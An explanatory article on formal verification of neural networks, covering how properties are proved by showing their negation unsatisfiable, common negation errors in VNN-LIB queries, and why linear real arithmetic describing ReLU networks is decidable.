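# Proving neural network safety properties by refuting their negation, and the limits set by decidability

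## What is being proved when a neural network is verified?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically, usually with a computer program, that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in some set. It belongs to formal methods, the branch of computer science that looks for proofs about programs and circuits, which engineers ordinarily test. Most of the interest is in networks whose mistakes can injure people, such as a controller that signals when an aircraft should turn or a classifier that recognizes road signs for a car. Researchers have held a yearly competition for verification programs since 2020, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked thirteen of them.

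Such a program proves only that one network, with fixed weights, has one mathematically stated property. Whether a program can always find either a proof or an input that violates the property depends on the functions in the network and how expressive a logic is needed to describe them. This is always possible for some kinds of network and provably impossible for others, while for one common family the answer is tied to an open problem in logic.

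### Networks as functions

A feed-forward network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another, layer by layer, with no loops. Each unit in a layer multiplies every number from the previous layer by a fixed weight, sums the products, adds a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the total. In matrix notation, a layer maps x to f(Ax + b), where A holds the weights, b holds the biases and f is the activation function. Verification starts after training has finished setting the weights.

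Without activation functions, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Its graph is two straight pieces, so it is much easier to reason about than a curved function such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The lecture notes by Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, contain a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, three ReLU units and one output:

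y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2)

On the input (0.3, 0.8) the three units give 0, 0.8 and 0, so y = 0.8. On (3, −2) they give 5, 0 and 2, so y = 5 + 0 − 2 = 3. Both times the output is the larger of the two inputs. This holds for every input because ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2) always equals x2, so y = max(0, x1 − x2) + x2 = max(x1, x2).

Trained networks can rarely be read this way. Bollig also gives a second network of the same shape, with weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −0.1. It outputs 3.049 on (3, 2) and 9.026 on (4, 9), which are close to the maximum but not equal to it, and nobody could tell from a glance at the weights how far its output is from the maximum on other inputs.

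### Properties

A property consists of an input condition and an output condition, which much of the literature calls the precondition and the postcondition. The network satisfies the property if every input that meets the input condition produces an output that meets the output condition. A counterexample is an input that meets the input condition but whose output does not meet the output condition.

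Suppose the input condition for the maximum network is that x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 1. With the output condition y ≤ 1, the property is true, because the larger of two numbers in that range is at most 1. With y ≤ 0.9 it is false, and a counterexample is (0.95, 0.4), where the output is 0.95. A network can closely approximate a function and still violate a property that the exact function satisfies. Bollig's second network, for example, violates even the weaker condition y ≤ 1, because it outputs about 1.06 on (1, 1).

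Verifying an image classifier proves that it has certain specified properties, not that it recognises cats correctly. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) calls full correctness an unrealistic goal for such tasks because no one can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, which is why people train networks to do it. People can still specify some of the behaviour they want or want to rule out. Albarghouthi thinks that specifying this behaviour is harder than verifying it, which matters because a proof is only as useful as the property it establishes.

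Local robustness is the property that researchers have studied most. A network is locally robust at a given input if it gives the same label to every input that differs from it by at most a small number δ in each coordinate. For an image, the input condition allows every pixel to change by up to δ. For the output condition, *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires the original label's score to stay above every other label's score. A network can be locally robust at one photograph but not at another, and the label it gives need not be correct.

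ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a different sort of example. Its logic was a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified avionics, so engineers trained 45 small networks, less than 3 megabytes in all, as a possible replacement. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a solver built to verify a prototype of these networks, which were still among the competition's benchmarks in 2026. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), its heading relative to one's own, and the two speeds. It returns a score for each of five pieces of advice (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right), and the lowest score marks the advice to follow.

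One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote down says, informally, that if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. Formally, the input condition is a box:

- distance between 250 and 400 feet
- intruder between 0.2 and 0.4 radians to the left of one's own heading (about 11 to 23 degrees)
- intruder's heading within 0.005 radians of directly opposite to one's own
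- own speed between 100 and 400 feet per second, and the intruder's between 0 and 400

The output condition is that "strong right" has the lowest of the five scores. "Near" is defined as a range in feet, so the proof does not cover an intruder at 401 feet.

### Why tests are not enough

A test runs the network on one input. A wrong output refutes the property, but a correct output shows only that the property holds for that input, and the box above contains infinitely many inputs. Katz and colleagues mention that earlier certification work tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which they judge insufficient to show that the networks contain no faulty behaviour.

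The gap between tests and proof is easy to exhibit on the maximum network. Suppose that an engineer has tested any finite number of inputs in the unit square and found y ≤ 1 each time. Choose a strip, from x1 = a to x1 = a + 2h, narrow enough to contain none of the tested values of x1, and add to the network the three units

(2/h) · [ReLU(x1 − a) − 2·ReLU(x1 − a − h) + ReLU(x1 − a − 2h)]

This expression is 0 everywhere outside the strip and rises to 2 in the middle of it. The altered network agrees with the old one on every test but violates the property inside the strip. Since the tests come out the same for a network that has the property and for one that lacks it, establishing that the property holds requires examining the weights.

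Random testing does no better when violations are rare. If the output condition is changed to y ≤ 0.9999, the property is false, but only about one in 5,000 random points in the unit square violates it. A run of 1,000 random tests therefore has about an 82 percent chance of finding no violation.

A deployed network has a finite number of possible inputs, because computers store numbers to limited precision, but there are far too many to test them all. Five 32-bit inputs allow up to 2^160 combinations. Even if each pixel in a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit could take only two of its permitted values, there would be 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) warn in *VNN-LIB 2.0* of a separate problem, which is that solvers often reason about real numbers rather than the limited-precision numbers that computers store.

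### The vocabulary of logic

To prove something about all of these inputs at once, a verifier turns the question into a formula. The simplest formulas are propositional. They contain variables that are either true or false, and the connectives ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ¬ (not); A ⇒ B, "if A then B", is short for ¬A ∨ B. A formula is *satisfiable* if at least one assignment of truth values to its variables makes it true, and *valid* if every assignment does. Albarghouthi's examples are handy:

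- (p ∨ q) ∧ (¬p ∨ r) is satisfiable: make p and r true and q false.
- (p ∨ q) ∧ ¬p ∧ ¬q is unsatisfiable, since the last two parts rule out everything that the first part allows.
- (¬p ∨ q) ∨ p is valid, because p is either true or false. A valid propositional formula is also known as a tautology.

First-order formulas can speak of objects, such as numbers, and of functions and relations on them. They also have two quantifiers, ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"). Bollig gives this one:

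∀x ∀y (x < y ⇒ ∃z (x < z ∧ z < y))

The formula means that there is a third object between any two different objects in the order. Whether it is true depends on what the objects are and what < means. It is true for the real numbers but false for the integers, since no integer lies between 0 and 1. Pure first-order logic leaves the meaning of < open, so there the formula is satisfiable but not valid.

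A *theory* removes this freedom by fixing how to read the symbols, for instance as arithmetic on the real numbers. Within a theory, satisfying a formula comes down to choosing values for its free variables, those that no quantifier governs. The formula 0 < x ∧ x < 1 is satisfiable in real arithmetic, by x = 0.5, and unsatisfiable in integer arithmetic. If N(x1, x2) stands for the output of the maximum network, the true property from above is a first-order sentence about the real numbers:

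∀x1 ∀x2 ((0 ≤ x1 ∧ x1 ≤ 1 ∧ 0 ≤ x2 ∧ x2 ≤ 1) ⇒ N(x1, x2) ≤ 1)

A class of yes-or-no questions is *decidable* if some algorithm halts with the right answer on every question in the class. Satisfiability of propositional formulas is decidable because a formula with n variables has 2^n assignments, and a program can try them all. A class is *semi-decidable* if some algorithm halts on every question whose answer is yes, but may run forever when the answer is no. Whether a given program ever stops is semi-decidable, since one can run it and wait, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that it is not decidable.

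If a class of questions is decidable, some algorithm will eventually answer every question in it, but there is no limit on how long that may take. For a formula with 300 variables, trying every assignment means checking about 2 × 10^90 cases. Undecidability also describes a whole class of questions, not a single one. Even if no algorithm can verify every network of some kind, it may still be easy to prove a property of one particular network of that kind, as it was for the maximum network.

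### What the solvers do

A SAT solver is a program that decides whether a propositional formula is satisfiable. It returns either "satisfiable", with an assignment that makes the formula true, or "unsatisfiable". For the first of Albarghouthi's formulas, it might return the assignment where p and r are true and q is false.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does the same for formulas whose basic parts are statements in a theory, such as x1 − x2 ≤ 0. Inside it, a SAT solver handles the "and", "or" and "not", and a separate procedure checks whether the arithmetic statements can all be true at once. When the answer is "satisfiable", the solver can supply numbers that satisfy the formula. A third possible answer is "unknown", which the solver cvc5 sometimes returns, for example on problems with quantifiers, according to its documentation (*SMT Solver Outputs*).

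The tools in the verification competition read their problems in a similar form. A query in VNN-LIB, the format that Roy and colleagues formalized, consists of constraints on the network's inputs and outputs, and the network comes in a separate file. The constraints describe a counterexample to the property. For the false property of the maximum network, they are 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 and y > 0.9, and a solver would answer "satisfiable" with values such as x1 = 0.95, x2 = 0.4 and y = 0.95. If the last constraint were y > 1 instead, the solver would answer "unsatisfiable". Under the competition's rules, as Ladner and colleagues describe them, that answer counts as a proof that the property holds.

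## Why is a property proved by showing that its negation has no solution?

A formula is valid if and only if its negation is unsatisfiable, so an answer of "unsatisfiable" for the negation proves the property. A verifier can therefore describe a counterexample in a formula and show that the formula has no solution, without examining infinitely many inputs.

### Valid formulas and unsatisfiable negations

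A propositional formula is valid if it is true under every assignment of truth values, and unsatisfiable if it is false under every assignment. Since ¬F has the opposite value to F under any assignment, F is valid exactly when ¬F is unsatisfiable.

The truth table of the tautology (¬p ∨ q) ∨ p makes this visible:

| p | q | (¬p ∨ q) ∨ p | negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false |
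| true | false | true | false |
| false | true | true | false |
| false | false | true | false |

For p ∨ q, the third column would contain one "false", in the row where p and q are both false. That row satisfies the negation, so it is the counterexample to the claim that p ∨ q is valid. The other three rows satisfy p ∨ q, so a formula that is not valid can still be satisfiable.

The same argument works within a theory such as real arithmetic, where an assignment gives numbers to the free variables. The table would have infinitely many rows, but the proof needs only that each assignment makes F either true or false, and never both. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) states the duality for theories in general.

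### From the property to the query

Write P for the input condition, Q for the output condition and N for the network. The property is then

∀x ∀y ((P(x) ∧ N(x) = y) ⇒ Q(y))

Three steps turn it into something a solver can work on.

1. A "for all" statement is false exactly when there is an exception. So the property is false exactly when ∃x ∃y ¬((P(x) ∧ N(x) = y) ⇒ Q(y)).
2. A ⇒ B is short for ¬A ∨ B, so its negation is A ∧ ¬B. The statement becomes ∃x ∃y (P(x) ∧ N(x) = y ∧ ¬Q(y)).
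3. A formula is satisfiable exactly when there are values that make it true, so the quantifiers can go. What remains is the *verification query*:

P(x) ∧ N(x) = y ∧ ¬Q(y)

If the query is satisfiable, the x in the satisfying assignment is a counterexample. If it is unsatisfiable, the property holds. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard practice as deciding a "for all" statement by looking for an input that satisfies P and violates Q. NeuralSAT, which Ladner and colleagues ranked fourth in the 2026 competition, works this way. It checks the conjunction of the network, the input condition and the negated output condition, and returns "unsat" if the property is valid (*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, 2023).

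### Writing the network as a formula

The weighted sums in a network are already linear equations. ReLU is not linear, but each of its two pieces is. If z is the number that goes into a ReLU and r the number that comes out, r = ReLU(z) is equivalent to

(z ≥ 0 ∧ r = z) ∨ (z ≤ 0 ∧ r = 0)

When z = 2, only the left side can be true, and r = 2. When z = −2, only the right side can be true, and r = 0. The cases overlap at z = 0, but both give r = 0 there.

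The maximum network has three ReLUs, so its query needs three such disjunctions. With inputs between 0 and 1 and the output condition y ≤ 1, the whole query is:

```
  0 ≤ x1 ∧ x1 ≤ 1 ∧ 0 ≤ x2 ∧ x2 ≤ 1        input condition
∧ z1 = x1 − x2 ∧ z2 = x2 ∧ z3 = −x2        weighted sums
∧ ((z1 ≥ 0 ∧ r1 = z1) ∨ (z1 ≤ 0 ∧ r1 = 0)) first ReLU
∧ ((z2 ≥ 0 ∧ r2 = z2) ∨ (z2 ≤ 0 ∧ r2 = 0)) second ReLU
∧ ((z3 ≥ 0 ∧ r3 = z3) ∨ (z3 ≤ 0 ∧ r3 = 0)) third ReLU
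∧ y = r1 + r2 − r3                         output
∧ y > 1                                    negated output condition
```

For the output condition y ≤ 0.9, only the last line changes, to y > 0.9. The query then has a solution:

- x1 = 0.95 and x2 = 0.4
- z1 = 0.55, z2 = 0.4 and z3 = −0.4
- r1 = 0.55, r2 = 0.4 and r3 = 0
- y = 0.95

With y > 1 there is no solution, since the property is true, but a solver has to derive this from the constraints alone.

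Each ReLU adds one equation and one disjunction, so the formula grows in proportion to the network. The number of ways to choose a case for every ReLU grows exponentially; three units give 8 combinations and n units give 2^n. Katz and colleagues note that a solver given plain disjunctions can end up working through all 2^n combinations, and that this happens in practice. Their solver therefore treats "r is the ReLU of z" as a basic relation, like ≤, and splits it into two cases only when necessary.

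### Why solvers look for satisfying assignments

One satisfying assignment is enough to refute a property, and it is quick to check. For example, running the maximum network on (0.95, 0.4) shows that it violates y ≤ 0.9. The competition relies on this kind of check when two tools disagree. Ladner and colleagues require the tool that reports a violation to prove it, and they run the network on the input it submits. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150.

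A property is valid only if it holds for every assignment, so checking a single assignment cannot prove it. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) emphasise in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that a verifier must prove that no counterexample can exist, not just fail to find one. A solver that runs out of time therefore leaves the property unproved, however long it searched.

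A formula is valid exactly when its negation has no solution, so a solver that checks satisfiability can also check validity, and no separate program is needed. Satisfiability is more convenient for a search because the solver can build an assignment piece by piece and abandon a partial choice, such as one case of a ReLU, as soon as it contradicts the other constraints. This rules out every input in that case at once.

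### Why the network equation stays as it is

In the property, the input condition and the equation N(x) = y are to the left of the arrow. The equation specifies that the y in the output condition is the network's output on x. Negating an implication keeps the left side and negates only the right, so the equation enters the query unchanged. Negating the equation too would let x = (0.5, 0.5) and y = 7 satisfy the query for y ≤ 1, since 7 is greater than 1 and is not the network's output on that input, but we would learn nothing about the network from these values.

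The derivation also requires that the formula encoding the network allow exactly one output for each input, as the network does. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) states a requirement of this kind as a theorem about its encoding of a classifier: the network gives input x the label ℓ if and only if the constraints for x and ℓ are satisfiable.

Suppose an engineer writes the two ReLU cases with strict inequalities, z > 0 and z < 0. Then no value of r is allowed when z = 0. If the input condition fixes x2 at 0, z2 is also 0 and the whole query is unsatisfiable. The false property y ≤ 0.9 then appears to be true, although the network outputs 0.95 on (0.95, 0).

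Leaving out the conditions on z can instead produce a false counterexample. If the formula for a ReLU is just r = z ∨ r = 0, the third unit can have r3 = −0.4 on the input (0.95, 0.4), which makes y = 0.55 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.35 and seems to refute y ≤ 1. This error is less dangerous because running the network on (0.95, 0.4) gives y = 0.95 and shows that the counterexample is false, whereas an answer of "unsatisfiable" comes with no input to run.

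### Errors of negation

Only the correct query separates the true property of the maximum network from the false one:

| Query | y ≤ 1 (true) | y ≤ 0.9 (false) |
|---|---|---|
| P(x) ∧ N(x) = y ∧ ¬Q(y) | unsatisfiable | satisfiable |
| P(x) ∧ N(x) = y ∧ Q(y) | satisfiable | satisfiable |
| ¬P(x) ∧ N(x) = y ∧ ¬Q(y) | satisfiable | satisfiable |
| P(x) ∧ N(x) ≠ y ∧ ¬Q(y) | satisfiable | satisfiable |

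If the output condition is mistakenly not negated, the query becomes P(x) ∧ N(x) = y ∧ Q(y), which is satisfiable if at least one permitted input gives a good output. For example, when Q(y) is y ≤ 0.9, the input (0.3, 0.8) satisfies the query because its output is 0.8. Like a single passed test, this shows only that the property holds for that input.

This mistake is easy to make because papers use Q differently. Cordeiro and colleagues use Q for the behaviour that the network should have. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) uses a query ⟨N, P, Q⟩ in which Q typically describes *undesirable* behaviour, so Q is already the negated property. Someone who copies Q from one setting to the other without negating it will check the wrong property.

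The negation of "if P then Q" is "P and not Q", so the input condition P stays unchanged. If P is also negated, the solver searches for bad outputs from inputs outside the permitted range. It might return the input (5, 0), where the output is 5, but the property makes no claim about that input.

**An impossible input condition** makes the property *vacuously* true. If no input satisfies P, nothing satisfies the query either, whatever the network does. Swapping two bounds is enough to cause this. If the ACAS Xu property from the previous section required the intruder to be at least 0.4 and at most 0.2 radians to the left, a solver would "prove" both that the network advises a strong right turn and that it never does.

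The remedy is to check that P is satisfiable on its own. For a box, this only requires comparing each lower bound with its upper bound. Another way is to run the query with Q as well as the one with ¬Q. Every permitted input has an output that satisfies either Q or ¬Q, so both queries can be unsatisfiable only if there are no permitted inputs.

An input condition can also be satisfiable but allow very few inputs. Roy and colleagues illustrate the file format with a sample query that requires each of ten input variables to be at least 0 and at most 0. Showing that this query is unsatisfiable would verify the network only on the all-zero input.

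The negation of y ≤ 1 is the strict inequality y > 1. If an engineer writes y ≥ 1 instead, the input (1, 0.3), where y = 1, satisfies the query and makes a true property look false. The reverse mistake is worse because it makes a false property look proved. The same input shows that the property y < 1 is false, but if the engineer negates it as y > 1 instead of y ≥ 1, the query is unsatisfiable, which looks like a proof.

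The simplex method is a standard procedure for solving linear constraints. Katz and colleagues present it with only =, ≤ and ≥, and mention that extended versions handle strict inequalities. Replacing > with ≥ in a query is a safe approximation because it can only add solutions, so if the new query is unsatisfiable, the original property is still proved.

Small tolerances raise the same issue. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated a constraint, and Ladner and colleagues point out that two contradictory answers could therefore both count as correct. One tool might prove y ≤ 1 while another submitted (1, 0.3) as a counterexample. Under the 2026 rules, the input must meet its constraints exactly. A counterexample whose output misses its constraint by at most 0.0001 still earns full points, but it cannot overturn another tool's proof.

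Definitions of robustness also differ on whether another label's score may equal the original label's. Bunel and colleagues allow this and Ren and colleagues do not, so an input on which the original label ties with another for the highest score is a counterexample only under Ren and colleagues' definition.

By De Morgan's laws, negating an "and" gives an "or" of the negated parts, and negating an "or" gives an "and" of the negated parts. In *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024) give the example of "x ≥ 7 and y < 3", whose negation is "x < 7 or y ≥ 3", so the inequalities change as well.

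The ACAS Xu property above requires "strong right" to have the lowest score. Its negation is that at least one of the other four scores is less than or equal to the score for "strong right". If an engineer joined the four comparisons with "and", an input would count as a counterexample only if "strong right" had the highest score or tied for it. A network that advised "weak right" somewhere in the box could then pass, as long as "strong right" had the second-lowest score there.

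The negation of another ACAS Xu property, which Cordeiro and colleagues use as an illustration, does join its four comparisons with "and". The property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead and moving towards one's own aircraft. A counterexample is an input on which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, which means it scores lower than each of the other four advisories.

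If a solver accepts only conditions joined by "and", an engineer can split an "or" into separate queries. Checking the strong-right property then takes four queries, one for each other piece of advice, and the property holds only if all four are unsatisfiable. Bunel and colleagues avoid the split by adding layers to the network that reduce the output condition to a single number, which is negative when the condition fails. For the strong-right property, ignoring ties, this number would be the smallest result of subtracting the "strong right" score from each of the other four scores.

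### How VNN-LIB states a query

In version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the competition's query format, the query for y ≤ 1 could be written like this, after a line with the version number:

```
(declare-network maximum
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.0))
```

Operators come before their arguments, and indices start at 0, so X[0] is x1. The type "real" allows the solver to treat the network as a function on the real numbers. Roy and colleagues define a query as satisfiable if some choice of inputs makes all its assertions true.

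The weights and ReLUs are in a separate network file in ONNX format. Under VNN-LIB's semantics, the network computes the outputs in the query from the inputs, so each input has exactly one output and the query contains no network equation that a user could negate by accident.

VNN-LIB files express the output condition using "and", "or", arithmetic and six comparisons. The language has no "not" and no quantifiers, so whoever writes the file has to negate the property by hand, as Cordeiro and colleagues observed of the earlier version. The files can also be long. Their example, a robustness property for an image classifier, takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. Version 2.0, announced in December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025), added a formal grammar and support for several networks in one query, but a constraint on an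 image still has to name each pixel separately.

Daggitt and colleagues automate the negation in their specification language, Vehicle. A user writes the property with "forall", and the compiler replaces "for all x, F" with "there is no x such that not F". It uses De Morgan's laws to push the "not" in front of F inwards until it reaches the comparisons, and negates each one. It then generates queries for "there is an x such that not F" and notes that their combined answer must be reversed. Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* describes the result as a folder of queries with a plan file that records how they relate to the original property.

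The compiler must also restate the property in terms of the network's inputs. If a user describes a situation by two numbers a0 and a1, but the network receives x0 = a0 + a1 and x1 = a0 − a1, the condition a0 > 0 becomes 0.5 · (x0 + x1) > 0. This method cannot handle properties that alternate "for all" and "there exists", because negation only swaps the two and always leaves a "for all" that the query language cannot express.

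## Which logics can a computer decide, and which one describes a ReLU network?

A program can decide whether a propositional formula is unsatisfiable by trying every assignment. No program can decide this for every first-order formula. However, linear real arithmetic is enough to describe a ReLU network. This is the first-order logic of the real numbers with addition, multiplication by rational constants and order, and a program can always decide whether a formula in it is unsatisfiable.

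### First-order validity is undecidable

A first-order formula is valid if it is true for every collection of objects and every meaning of its function and relation symbols. There are infinitely many of these combinations, so a truth table cannot list them all. In 1928, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would decide validity, and called this the "main problem of mathematical logic". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in 1936 that no such procedure exists.

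Turing's proof rests on the undecidability of halting, for which *Turing Computability* (Schwarz, 2025) gives a short argument. Suppose a program H could always determine whether a program halts on a given input. Then we could write a program D that takes a program's code and uses H to check whether that program halts on its own code. D loops forever if it does and halts if it doesn't. D would then halt on its own code exactly if it did not halt on it, so H cannot exist.

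The next step is to turn any program into a formula that is valid exactly when the program halts. Turing (1936) did this for machines that print symbols on a tape. The lecture slides *Undecidability* use register machines, which store natural numbers and are easier to follow. Here is a program of that kind, with two registers a and b that both start at 0:

1. Add 1 to b.
2. If a = b, go to line 1.

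The program halts when it reaches line 3, which does not exist. After line 1, a is 0 and b is 1, so it goes straight to line 3 instead of jumping back.

To write this as a formula, let Reach(a, b, k) mean that the program reaches line k with the numbers a and b in its registers. Let s(x) mean the number after x, so that 1 is short for s(0), 2 for s(s(0)) and so on. The program then becomes a list of premises:

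- Reach(0, 0, 1)
- ∀a ∀b (Reach(a, b, 1) ⇒ Reach(a, s(b), 2))
- ∀a ∀b ((Reach(a, b, 2) ∧ a = b) ⇒ Reach(a, b, 1))
- ∀a ∀b ((Reach(a, b, 2) ∧ ¬(a = b)) ⇒ Reach(a, b, 3))
- ∀x ¬(0 = s(x)), and ∀x ∀y (s(x) = s(y) ⇒ x = y)

The whole formula, "if all the premises are true, then ∃a ∃b Reach(a, b, 3)", is valid. Whatever the symbols mean, the premises imply Reach(0, 0, 1), then Reach(0, 1, 2) and, since 0 and 1 are different, Reach(0, 1, 3).

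If line 1 is instead "set b to 0", the registers stay equal, so the program jumps back forever. In the second premise, s(b) becomes 0, and the new formula is not valid. It is false when the objects are the natural numbers and Reach is true only of (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 2), the two states the program visits, because all the premises are then true and the conclusion is false.

The same construction works for every register program. If the program halts, the premises lead to the halting state one step at a time under any meaning of the symbols, so the formula is valid. Conversely, if the formula is valid, it is true when Reach has its intended meaning, so the program halts. A program that decided validity could therefore decide halting, which is impossible.

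### A search for a proof may never end

Validity is still semi-decidable. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, from his doctoral thesis of 1930, shows that a first-order formula is valid if and only if it has a proof from a fixed set of axioms and rules. A program can check whether a given text is a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) explains that the program can therefore go through all texts in order of length and stop when it finds a proof of the formula. This search ends for the halting program above but runs forever for the looping program, and no general method can determine whether a search that is still running will end.

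Refuting the negation does not avoid this problem. A theorem prover can negate a formula F and try to derive a contradiction, and if F is valid, it will eventually find one. If F is not valid, ¬F is satisfiable, so there is no contradiction to find and the search may never end. No other search can recognize every satisfiable formula either. If one could, we could decide validity by running it on ¬F alongside the search for a contradiction, because one of the two would always stop.

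In pure first-order logic, unlike with neural networks, "unsatisfiable" is easier to check than "satisfiable", because a proof of contradiction is a finite text, while a satisfiable formula may be satisfied only by infinite structures. For example, the last two premises above require 0, s(0), s(s(0)) and so on all to be different, so no finite structure can show that the looping program's formula is not valid.

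### Why the theorem does not reach a ReLU network

The proof by Church and Turing concerns formulas whose symbols can mean anything. The slides *First-Order Logic Theories* give two examples. The equation 3 + 4 = 5 is satisfiable in pure first-order logic, because + can stand for an operation other than addition. The formula 10 < 9 can be true if the only objects are 0 and 1, every even numeral stands for 0, every odd numeral stands for 1, and < keeps its usual meaning.

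A verification query does not allow any of this, because its theory is real arithmetic. It also has no symbol like Reach, whose meaning the formula itself must define. Under a single fixed interpretation, every sentence (a formula without free variables) is either true or false, so it is valid exactly when it is satisfiable.

However, fixing the interpretation of its symbols is not enough to make a logic decidable. The textbook chapter *Decision Procedures for First-Order Logic* states that for most structures, no algorithm can determine which sentences are true. The integers with addition and multiplication are one example. The decidability of linear real arithmetic therefore needs its own proof.

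Turing remarked that if, for every formula, either it or its negation were provable, a program could decide any formula by listing all proofs until one of the two appeared. Pure first-order logic does not meet this condition, because some formulas are true under one interpretation and false under another, so neither they nor their negations are provable. The method works for linear real arithmetic, which has axioms that prove or disprove every sentence in its language. But the procedure used to show this also decides the sentences directly, so listing proofs is unnecessary.

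### Eliminating variables

A formula of linear real arithmetic compares weighted sums such as 0.5x + 3y − 2, in which every weight is a rational number. It can combine these comparisons with "and", "or" and "not" and quantify any variable with ∀ or ∃, but it cannot multiply one variable by another.

The simplest case is a list of comparisons joined by "and". Joseph Fourier found a method for it in 1826, and Theodore Motzkin rediscovered it in 1936. Fourier–Motzkin elimination removes one variable at a time, in such a way that the new list has a solution exactly when the old one does. To remove x:

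1. If an equation contains x, solve it for x and substitute the result everywhere else.
2. Otherwise, solve every inequality that contains x for x. Each one becomes a lower bound or an upper bound on x.
3. Replace them all by the requirement that every lower bound is at most every upper bound, or strictly less if either of the two inequalities was strict.

If x has only lower bounds, or only upper bounds, we can drop those inequalities, since a large enough or small enough x will satisfy them. Otherwise, step 3 doesn't change whether the inequalities can be satisfied, because if every lower bound is below every upper bound, x can take a value between the largest lower bound and the smallest upper bound.

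The query for the maximum network and the property y ≤ 1 splits into eight such lists, one for each choice of ReLU cases. Take the list in which the first two units pass on their input and the third returns 0. The equations then give y = (x1 − x2) + x2 = x1, and these inequalities remain:

0 ≤ x1, x1 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x2, x2 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ x1, 1 < x1

The lower bound on x2 is 0 and its upper bounds are 1 and x1. Removing x2 therefore produces 0 ≤ 1, which is true, and 0 ≤ x1, which is already in the list. Now x1 has the lower bounds 0 and 1 and the upper bound 1. Removing x1 produces 0 ≤ 1 and 1 < 1. The second is false, so this list has no solution. The other seven lists also end in a contradiction, which proves the property.

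For the false property y ≤ 0.9, the last step produces 0.9 < 1, which is true, so there is a solution. We can find one by working through the steps in reverse, first choosing x1 between 0.9 and 1, say 0.95, and then x2 between 0 and 0.95, say 0.4. This is the counterexample from the previous section.

The same method handles quantifiers, starting with the innermost. An ∃ in front of an "or" can move inside to each part, which is then a list of comparisons from which the method removes the variable. A ∀x can be rewritten as ¬∃x¬. When no variables are left, a program can check the remaining comparisons between constants.

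Suppose we want to know whether a single ReLU can output every real number. The sentence is

∀y ∃x ((x ≥ 0 ∧ y = x) ∨ (x ≤ 0 ∧ y = 0))

In the first part, substituting y for x leaves y ≥ 0. In the second, x has only an upper bound, so y = 0 is left. The sentence becomes ∀y (y ≥ 0 ∨ y = 0), which is the same as ∀y (y ≥ 0), or ¬∃y (y < 0). Here y has only an upper bound, so ∃y (y < 0) is true and the original sentence is false, as it should be, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Unlike VNN-LIB, elimination can therefore handle sentences that alternate "for all" and "there is".

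Each step removes a variable, so the procedure always halts. But the lists can grow very quickly, and practical solvers use faster methods.

### A second proof, with automata

Bollig proves the same theorem differently, following an idea of the logician Julius Richard Büchi. The proof represents real numbers in binary, as infinite strings of digits. The number 6.5 can be written as +110.1000… or +110.0111…, just as 1 can be written as 0.999… in decimal. A Büchi automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads such a string and accepts it if the machine passes through one of its final states infinitely often.

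To handle several variables, the automaton reads their digits side by side, with the binary points aligned. A few small automata recognize the basic relations. The one for x + y = z checks the addition digit by digit and stores little more than the carry. Doubling a number means adding it to itself, multiplying by any other whole number can be done with doublings and additions, and x = (m/n)·y is equivalent to n·x = m·y.

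Each logical operator then corresponds to an operation on automata. The automaton for "or" accepts whatever either of two automata accepts, and the automaton for "not" accepts exactly the strings that the original rejects. The automaton for ∃x reads the input without the digits of x, and accepts if some choice of those digits would have made the original accept. The final automaton for a sentence accepts something exactly when the sentence is true. A computer can decide whether a Büchi automaton accepts anything by looking for a final state that the automaton can reach and then return to.

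This proof is easy to extend. A number is an integer if the digits after its binary point are all 0 (or all 1), which a small automaton can check. Linear real arithmetic therefore remains decidable with an added symbol for "x is an integer". Verification also remains decidable when a property of a ReLU network requires some inputs to be whole numbers, such as a person's age in years.

### A logic for properties of networks

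Bollig's specification language, neural network logic, is linear real arithmetic with one extra kind of statement, N(x1, …, xm) = (y1, …, yn), where N is a particular network with rational weights. The statement is true if the network outputs y1, …, yn on the input x1, …, xm.

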